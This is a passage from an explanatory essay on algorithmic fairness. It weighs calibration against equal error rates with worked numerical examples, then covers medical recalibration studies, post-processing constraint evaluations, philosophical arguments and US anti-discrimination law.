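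At the lower cutoff, recalibration improved calibration in every group but raised the standard deviation of false-negative rates across groups from 2.0 to 3.8 points. At the higher cutoff, it made both error rates and calibration less equal. For Black men, the score went from 3 points too high to 7 points too low, although the uncertainty interval for the recalibrated score ran from almost 20 points too low to 1 point too high. All four corrections were fitted on just 2,562 people, few of whom had high scores, so a single correction for everyone might have been safer at the higher cutoff.

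*Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studied the same medical decision using American insurance claims from patients aged 40 to 75 with no history of cardiovascular disease or statin use. In the original model, both the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate were highest for Black patients and lowest for Asian patients, in line with how common the disease was in each group.

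Pfohl and colleagues penalized differences between groups in the scores of patients with the same outcome, and gradually increased the penalty. The groups' error rates converged, as intended. A weak penalty also improved calibration, because it happened to offset the original model's overestimates of everyone's risk. A strong penalty pushed all scores toward the average risk, so they were too high for low-risk patients and too low for high-risk ones.

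To measure the harm, the researchers calculated net benefit, which is the number of heart attacks and strokes that treatment prevents, minus its side effects on the same scale. They assumed a statin lowers anyone's risk by 27.5%. Strong penalties clearly reduced net benefit in every racial and ethnic group, including those whose error rates the penalty was meant to improve. Most of the loss came from miscalibration, and choosing new cutoffs to account for it recovered much of the lost benefit. Even with the new cutoffs, no penalized model had a higher net benefit than the original model.

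This is good evidence against equalized odds for this decision, but it depends on several assumptions. If treatment has the same benefits and harms for everyone at a given level of risk, accurate scores with one cutoff are close to the best policy by definition. The researchers also assume that the records are equally accurate for all groups and that there are enough statins for everyone who qualifies. The result might not hold where one group's heart attacks often go unrecorded, or where patients compete for a limited number of places.

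The differences can be small when the outcome is rare. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* describes an earlier model that Pfohl and colleagues built using health records from more than 250,000 patients and a training method that discourages unequal error rates. Among patients who had a heart attack or stroke, the distance between women's and men's score distributions fell by almost two-thirds, from 0.017 to 0.006, but the original distance was only 1.7 percentage points per patient. The method had a negligible effect on differences by race.

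### Other medical models

Newer studies mostly check both standards without trying to correct either. A Jordanian model of cardiovascular risk shows the conflict clearly. *Real-World Pharmacotherapy-Driven Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Using Interpretable Machine Learning* reports acceptable calibration for both sexes but very different error rates at a single cutoff. The model missed 24% of positive women and 10% of positive men, and it flagged 20% of negative women and 51% of negative men. It also ranked risk more accurately among women than among men, so base rates alone don't explain the gap. The paper suggests recalibrating by sex as one remedy, but that would change little if the scores are already calibrated.

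*Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults* tested a single Platt scaling for all patients. The scaling improved overall calibration but increased the relative differences in calibration error between groups, especially by sex and housing stability. The study measures these differences as ratios, which can rise even when calibration improves for every group. For example, if one group's error fell from 0.10 to 0.02 and another's from 0.12 to 0.04, the ratio would rise from 1.2 to 2.

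Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, examined the model that won a 2020 melanoma detection competition. In 10,982 images, they found no significant difference in how well the model ranked women's and men's lesions within either of two age groups. But when they ran a statistical test for miscalibrated subgroups, they found that the model overestimated some risks and underestimated others, with age as the most important demographic factor.

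The reported counts show the reverse of the COMPAS pattern, with nearly equal error rates but different precision across age groups. Melanoma was present in 1.3% of lesions from people under 50 and 3.4% of those from older people. At a cutoff that caught 95% of melanomas overall, the model missed about 6% of them in each group and flagged 31% of harmless lesions in younger people and 28% in older people. About 4% of the flagged lesions were melanomas in the younger group, compared with about 10% in the older group.

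Dominique and colleagues didn't recalibrate the model, so their study can't show how much recalibration would have changed the error rates. Their test also allowed no tolerance, and with so many images it could reject a score for deviations too small to matter. Its result therefore gives little indication of how large the errors were.

### Separate cutoffs in simulated hospitals

In simulations by Roy and colleagues, Platt scaling by insurance group narrowed the error-rate gap in only 19 of 48 runs. They then added a second step, choosing a separate cutoff for each group to make error rates as equal as possible while keeping at least 96% of the original accuracy.

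| | Largest gap in either error rate | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.509 | 0.064 |
| Platt scaling by group | 0.518 | 0.058 |
| Platt scaling and separate cutoffs | 0.224 | 0.058 |

The cutoffs reduced the gap in all 48 runs, by an average of 28.5 percentage points, but an average gap of 22 points remained. The search may have missed cutoffs that would have reduced it further, and the accuracy requirement ruled out others. Calibration error stayed the same because cutoffs don't change the scores. The conflict now appears in the decisions, since two patients with the same risk can be treated differently depending on their insurance.

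Although the patients are simulated, the results show how small samples can make gaps hard to detect. For age, the largest gap averaged 11 points and was not statistically significant for any of the 16 diseases. But the smallest age group contained only about 30 positives, so the audit could reliably detect only gaps of about 33 points or more. A hospital that found no significant difference in such an audit would learn very little about whether a gap exists.

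### Equalizing constraints in eight evaluations

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) reports eight evaluations of Fairlearn's version of Hardt and colleagues' method, two of which used the same law school data. The study measures how well the method equalizes error rates, but not how it affects calibration. The table gives the largest gap between any two groups in either error rate for gradient-boosted trees.

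| Data | Groups | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 100.0 points | 65.9 points |
| Income, American census | Race | 76.7 | 41.7 |
| Law school | Race | 52.8 | 0.7 |
| Consumer loans | Income | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Farm business loans | Type of business | 7.3 | 17.7 |
| Medical spending survey | Race | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| Student mathematics grades | Sex | 31.4 | 11.4 |

Across all models in the study, the gap narrowed in 15 of 21 cases and widened in 6. Narla also tested a constraint that requires equal flag rates. It helped in 9 of the 14 cases where flag rates originally differed by more than 20 points, but made matters worse in 3 of the 4 cases where they differed by less than 5 points. Those four cases come from only two loan datasets, so they are weak evidence for a general rule.

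The farm loans show how a nearly equal model can become less equal. The original model predicted default for only about 2% of businesses of any type, which left little room for a gap. The software chooses cutoffs that give equal importance to detecting defaults and non-defaults, which raised the predicted default rate to between 16% and 19%, although only 5% of borrowers defaulted. The gap in predicted default rates grew from 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points. Narla didn't test the new cutoffs without the fairness constraint, so the results don't show how much each contributed to the increase.

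The same change can equalize predictions across income groups without helping low-income applicants. Among consumer borrowers, the model originally predicted default 2.8 times as often for the lowest income group as for the highest. The constraint brought this ratio close to 1, but by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers at every income level, twice the actual rate.

Very small groups distorted several of the other results. The COMPAS gap was 100 points because the test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and a group of one can only have a rate of 0% or 100%. With groups of fewer than 30 people excluded, the original gap was 29.6 points. Excluding these groups also reversed four of the five failures among the cases with large differences in flag rates.

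The fifth failure was a random forest that predicted student grades. Narla had chosen its cutoffs on the training records, which a random forest fits almost perfectly, so the cutoffs worked badly for new students. With cutoffs chosen on separate records, the constraint reduced the difference in flag rates from 23.5 to 0.7 points instead of increasing it to 36.3.

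## Choosing between calibration and equal error rates

An institution that can't meet both standards has to decide which matters more, and the mathematics doesn't settle that. Kleinberg and colleagues say they aren't recommending how to handle the conflict. The principle that fairness means treating like cases alike doesn't settle it either, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out, it can support either standard. It supports calibration if people with the same risk count as alike, since a score should then mean the same thing for everyone who gets it, and equal error rates if people with the same outcome count as alike, since they should then face the same chance of a mistake.

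### The argument from coins

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) argues that, of the eleven statistical criteria he considers, only calibration within groups could be necessary for fairness. He imagines people who are each randomly given a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads.

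The obvious method uses the number on the label as the score and predicts heads whenever it is above 0.5. It doesn't take the rooms into account, and no other method could predict better, so Hedden considers it perfectly fair. In his example, room A has 12 people with a 0.75 chance of heads and 8 with a 0.125 chance. Room B has 10 people with a 0.6 chance and 10 with a 0.4 chance. In the table, heads counts as positive, and we assume that the coins land exactly in proportion to their chances.

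| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False-negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| Average score among negatives | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Average score among positives | 0.69 | 0.52 |

The scores are calibrated in both rooms but violate all ten other criteria, even though the base rates are equal. Hedden concludes that none of the ten is necessary for fairness, since a perfectly fair method can violate them. He doesn't claim that calibration is sufficient for fairness, and he accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of some other unfairness.

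*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarizes a reply by Hertweck, Viganò, Heitz and Loi, which argues that morally distinct types of predictions need different fairness constraints. Defendants do differ from coins, because a coin's label contains everything anyone could know about the flip, whereas a defendant's score is based on other people's records, which a developer selected. If the predictions in room B were worse because nobody had read the labels there, the people in that room would have a legitimate complaint.

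The rooms also differ from real groups in that they don't affect the coins. Hedden extends his argument to real behavior, such as defaulting on a loan, and to people whose circumstances may be unjust, but he still assigns them to rooms at random. He acknowledges that race and sex affect people's circumstances. His example therefore convincingly shows that unequal error rates don't always mean unfairness, but it gives little evidence of how often they do in practice.

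### What a score means for one person

Defenders of calibration often say that it makes a score mean the same thing for everyone. Hu (2024) objects in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that each person belongs to many groups, and that only a perfect predictor is calibrated in all of them. In her example, everyone scores 8 out of 10, which is supposed to mean a risk of 80%. The table shows the share of positives in each of eight equally large groups.

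| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |
| All | 92.5% | 67.5% |

The score is calibrated by race, by age and by combinations of the two, but not by sex. Emily, a white woman aged 20, has a risk of 80% if we go by her race or age, 67.5% if we go by her sex, and 70% if we go by all three. Philosophers call this choice of group the reference class problem, and Hu argues that calibration by race assumes an answer to it without defending one. An institution that knew the right group for each person could look up the risk directly and wouldn't need the assurance that calibration offers.

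Hu is right that calibration by race doesn't reveal Emily's true risk. But it does mean that a judge who sees only a defendant's score and race has no statistical reason to read the score differently because of race, and that is enough for many purposes. This limited assurance is worth having where racial discrimination is the main concern, although Hu also argues against defending calibration as a property of groups.

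Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, questions whether miscalibration is unfair. He argues that we don't think it entails unfair bias in ordinary settings such as hiring, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. Among applicants with the same interview rating, older ones might succeed slightly more often than younger ones, and few people would call the employer biased for that reason alone. It would be harder to excuse an employer who knew of a large discrepancy and ignored it.

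### What unequal error rates show

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) objects to equal error rates on statistical grounds. A group's error rates depend on how risk is distributed among its members, as well as on how the institution treats them. Even if an institution has accurate scores and uses the same cutoff for everyone, groups with different distributions of risk will generally have different error rates. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality.

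The earlier example with scores of 0.8 and 0.2 shows how misleading error rates can be. Suppose a court detains everyone who scores 0.8, and the police then arrest another 500 members of group 1, who all score 0.2. The court releases them, and 400 don't reoffend.

| | Group 1 before | Group 1 after | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 20% | 11.1% | 7.7% |
| False-negative rate | 20% | 33.3% | 42.9% |

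Both gaps between the groups shrink by more than half, although the court treats each defendant as before. The only change is that the police have arrested 500 more low-risk people in group 1.

Corbett-Davies and Goel add that equalizing error rates often means overstating the risk of some people in one group and understating it for some people in another, which can harm both groups. A judge also can't treat all future non-offenders alike, because she knows only each person's risk, not whether they will offend.

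These are strong reasons not to treat a gap in error rates as proof of discrimination, but they don't fully answer the complaint behind equalized odds. The institution that designs the system can estimate from past cases which groups will bear its mistakes, even if the judge can't identify those mistakes in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes David Gray Grant's argument that disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes. A man in a poor neighborhood who would repay a loan may have nothing in his records to distinguish him from neighbors who would default. A calibrated score may give the correct risk for those records, but he is still more likely to be wrongly refused than a similarly reliable person from a richer area.

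According to the same article, Deborah Hellman takes a position between the two sides, regarding a difference in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as a sign of possible unfairness, not as unfairness in itself. In the example, before the extra arrests, the court makes 100 errors of each kind in group 1, but 50 false positives and 150 false negatives in group 2. The single cutoff gives the two errors the same relative weight in both groups, so the difference in ratios comes entirely from the groups' different distributions of risk. An auditor who finds such a difference should look for its cause, which may be harmless.

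### Calibrated scores that discriminate

A serious weakness of calibration is that an institution can satisfy it while ignoring information about a group it wants to disadvantage. Suppose a hospital treats everyone who scores at least 0.5. If it gives everyone in group 2 a score of 0.35, the group's base rate, the scores are calibrated but nobody in the group gets treatment, including the 250 people whose risk would be 80% if the hospital used all its information. If a court used the same scores to detain everyone at 0.3 or above, it would jail all 1,000 members of the group, including 750 whose risk is only 20%.

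Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, the illegal practice of restricting loans in minority neighborhoods. A bank could score applicants by neighborhood and ignore their income and credit history. If minority and majority applicants from the same neighborhood default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated by race. The bank can then use the scores to refuse creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk neighborhoods. A developer can cause the same harm unintentionally by leaving out an important predictor.

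An audit that checks only calibration would miss this. Comparing error rates would reveal it, because the hospital misses 100% of positives in group 2 and 20% in group 1. An auditor could also compare how well the score separates positives from negatives in each group and ask what information the developer had but didn't use.

Corbett-Davies and Goel's own proposal avoids the loophole. They would require the institution to produce the most accurate risk estimates it can and, in most cases, to apply the same cutoff to everyone. Such estimates will typically be calibrated, but Corbett-Davies and Goel consider this largely incidental. They also allow exceptions to the single cutoff. For example, a bank might help spread wealth better over time by using a separate lending standard for each group.

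### When the recorded outcome is biased

Both standards compare scores with recorded outcomes, so neither can reveal bias in the records. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 people in each of two groups commit another crime, and that the police arrest 300 of the offenders in the first group but only 200 in the second. A tool that predicts arrests perfectly would give a score of 1 to everyone whom the police will arrest and 0 to everyone else.

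Measured against the arrest records, the tool is calibrated and makes no errors in either group, so it meets both standards. But it misses 25% of the people who commit crimes in the first group and 50% in the second. It also flags 50% more people in the first group, although the two groups offend equally often. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) notes more generally that neither standard explicitly forbids a model from preserving an existing bias.

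The same problem arises in medicine. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* cites a 2019 study in which Obermeyer and colleagues examined an American model that used healthcare costs as a proxy for patients' needs. Black patients had historically had less access to care, so their costs understated how ill they were, and the model underestimated their needs. A score can be perfectly calibrated for costs and still underestimate a group's needs in this way.

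The best remedy is to predict an outcome the institution can measure more fairly. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting arrests for violent crime instead of all arrests, because researchers believe violent crime arrests are less subject to bias. If no better outcome is available, an auditor can compare how often the model flags each group, which requires no outcome data. According to the medical review, this check might have exposed the problem with healthcare costs earlier. However, flag rates also differ when the groups' true risks differ, so a gap is only a reason to investigate.

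Even when records are accurate, acting on them can add to past injustice. If discrimination has left a group with less wealth, a bank may correctly predict more defaults in that group and deny loans to more of the group's members. Hellman argues that adding to the injustice in this way gives the bank a moral reason not to act on the prediction, although other reasons can outweigh it. Neither calibration nor equalized odds addresses this concern.

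### Legal limits on using group membership

Recalibrating scores by group and giving each group its own cutoff both require using people's group membership. Hedden describes a version of the coin case in which the coins have no labels, but everyone in room A has a 10% chance of heads and everyone in room B has a 30% chance. The only way to calibrate the scores is to base them on the room. If fairness can't require both calibration and blindness to group membership, Hedden would be inclined to give up blindness.

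American institutions often don't have that option. Under the Constitution, courts apply heightened scrutiny to government decisions explicitly based on race or sex. When Corbett-Davies and Goel wrote in 2018, universities could still consider race in admissions to promote diversity, but the Supreme Court ended such programs in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023).

Courts have been more willing to accept the use of sex. Among defendants with comparable records, women generally pose a lower risk of later violence than men do, so a score that ignores sex can overstate women's risk. Some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, therefore use sex-specific tools. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court rejected a defendant's objection to COMPAS's use of sex, partly because including sex made the tool more accurate.

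The law is especially strict about hiring. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cutoffs, based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Read literally, the Act rules out both recalibration by group and the method of Hardt and colleagues.

A model that ignores group membership can still be illegal in areas such as employment and housing if it has an unjustified adverse effect on a protected group. This doctrine of disparate impact comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma for promotion. The requirement excluded many Black employees and had little relation to job performance. Disparate impact depends on how many people a practice excludes and whether the employer can justify it, so it doesn't correspond to either calibration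 or equalized odds. In April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, though the order could not repeal the statutes.

*Beyond Incompatibility* (Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues, 2022) observes that the law generally prohibits discrimination without preferring one statistical measure, and that courts often balance conflicting rights. It proposes a method called FAIM that similarly balances conflicting fairness criteria. FAIM computes three versions of each group's scores, one satisfying calibration, one balance for the negative class and one balance for the positive class, and combines them using weights that the institution chooses. The paper suggests FAIM could help institutions comply with conflicting duties, including those under the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of high-risk systems to assess and reduce the risk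 of discrimination.

The weights make the compromise explicit, which would help a court or regulator examine it. But the combined score no longer has a simple meaning, and a reader would need to know the weights and the scored person's group to work out the risk. The method also changes scores by group, so it could face the same legal objections as other corrections that do so.

An institution that can't use group membership in its decisions may still be able to use it in audits. It can then look for better predictors that explain the difference between groups, or train the model with a constraint on error rates, as Zafar and colleagues did.

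### Four kinds of decision

Calibration matters most when a professional combines the score with other information, because miscalibrated scores give the professional a reason to treat groups differently, as Kleinberg and colleagues note. If a developer shifted the scores to equalize error rates, a doctor who knew how common the disease was in each group could shift them back. Even when scores are calibrated, Pleiss and colleagues note, readers' biases may lead them to treat equal scores differently across groups. In a study by Albright, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, judges were more likely to depart from bail recommendations and impose cash bail for Black defendants than for white defendants. The institution should therefore also compare error rates in the final decisions, since a gap there may come from the readers and not the score.

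Calibration also has a strong claim when a guideline recommends treatment above a fixed level of risk, because a miscalibrated score applies the guideline to the wrong people. The net benefit of treatment at a cutoff c can be measured as

TPR · μ − FPR · (1 − μ) · c/(1 − c),

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. In the original example with a cutoff of 0.5, this is 300 per 1,000 people in group 1 and 150 in group 2. The most accurate decisions with equal error rates lower it to 227 and 114. Group 2 is worse off overall despite getting more treatments, because most of the extra ones go to people who don't need them.

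*Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, a 2026 review of 63 measures from 42 studies, calls equalized odds "inadvisable" for clinical models. Its main objection is that combining two error rates into one measure makes the result hard to interpret. It accepts reporting the two rates separately, with caution. A difference in the rate of missed cases can show that a model detects a disease poorly in one group, even if equalizing the rates would be the wrong response.

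The review also urges caution with measures of calibration, which it says should be reported with a calibration curve for each group and a measure of how well the model separates positives from negatives. It recommends comparing net benefit by group where there is a clear clinical rationale, though it calls for more testing of this approach. In one of its examples, researchers predicted diabetes in 477,558 British patients using a cutoff of 15%. Including ethnicity in the model improved net benefit for Asian and Black patients. The review favors ensuring a minimum acceptable performance for every group over pursuing equality regardless of the consequences.

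The case for equal false-positive rates is strongest when a flag leads to punishment or detention, because the people wrongly flagged suffer for the benefit of others. Sandra Mayson and Grant point out that more false positives among Black defendants seem unfair if the result is jail, but not if it is a beneficial service. Calibration is also less reassuring here, because arrest records may be biased. Yet equalizing the rates can harm innocent people. In the example, the most accurate decisions with equal error rates reduce the number of non-offenders detained by about 24 in group 1 but increase it by about twice as much in group 2.

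The court could instead keep its policy for group 2 unchanged and detain only 38% of group 1's high scorers, chosen at random. This would equalize the false-positive rates and spare 62 people who wouldn't reoffend, but it would release 246 more people who would reoffend. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the crimes are and how much harm detention does.

Robert Long suggests that if an error is more harmful for one group, the institution should adjust that group's cutoff accordingly. If wrongful detention were twice as bad as wrongful release for members of one group and equally bad for members of the other, the cutoffs would be 0.67 and 0.5. The scores would stay calibrated, but an American court could hardly set such cutoffs by race. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues for moving from formal to substantive fairness, which would mean changing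 more than the algorithm. For instance, a court could shorten detention or replace it with supervision, so that false positives do less harm to people in every group.

When a benefit is scarce, equal opportunity is attractive because qualified people in each group have the same chance of getting it. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a football advertisement, where a woman who wants to see it should get the same score as a man who does. But calibration helps the institution direct limited places to the people most likely to benefit.

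The two aims can be compatible if there are too few places for all the top candidates. Suppose the positives in the example are the people who would benefit from a program, and the program has 600 places, while 750 people score 0.8.

| | Same lottery for all high scorers | Equal chance for positives |
|---|---|---|
| Places for group 1 | 400 | 353 |
| Places for group 2 | 200 | 247 |
| Positives who get a place, group 1 | 64.0% | 56.5% |
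| Positives who get a place, group 2 | 45.7% | 56.5% |
| Places that go to positives | 480 | 480 |

The second allocation helps just as many people and keeps the scores calibrated. But a high scorer has a 71% chance of a place in group 1 and a 99% chance in group 2, so the program has to justify treating people with the same score differently. With 750 places or more, every high scorer could get one, and equalizing positives' chances between the groups would waste places on people less likely to benefit.

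In all four situations, the institution should follow the advice of Pleiss and colleagues to choose the goal that matters most and improve the data for the group that does worse on it. Suppose a hospital is mainly concerned about missed cases and gets a better test for group 2. The new score is 0.9 for 300 members, 270 of them positive, and about 0.11 for the other 700, 80 of them positive. With a cutoff of 0.5, the group's false-negative rate falls from 42.9% to 22.9%, close to group 1's 20%, and its false-positive rate falls from 7.7% to 4.6%. The scores remain calibrated, and nobody in group 1 loses treatment. However, the gap in false-positive rates grows from 12.3 to 15.4 percentage points, so a court mainly worried about wrongful detention should start by collecting better data on group 1.
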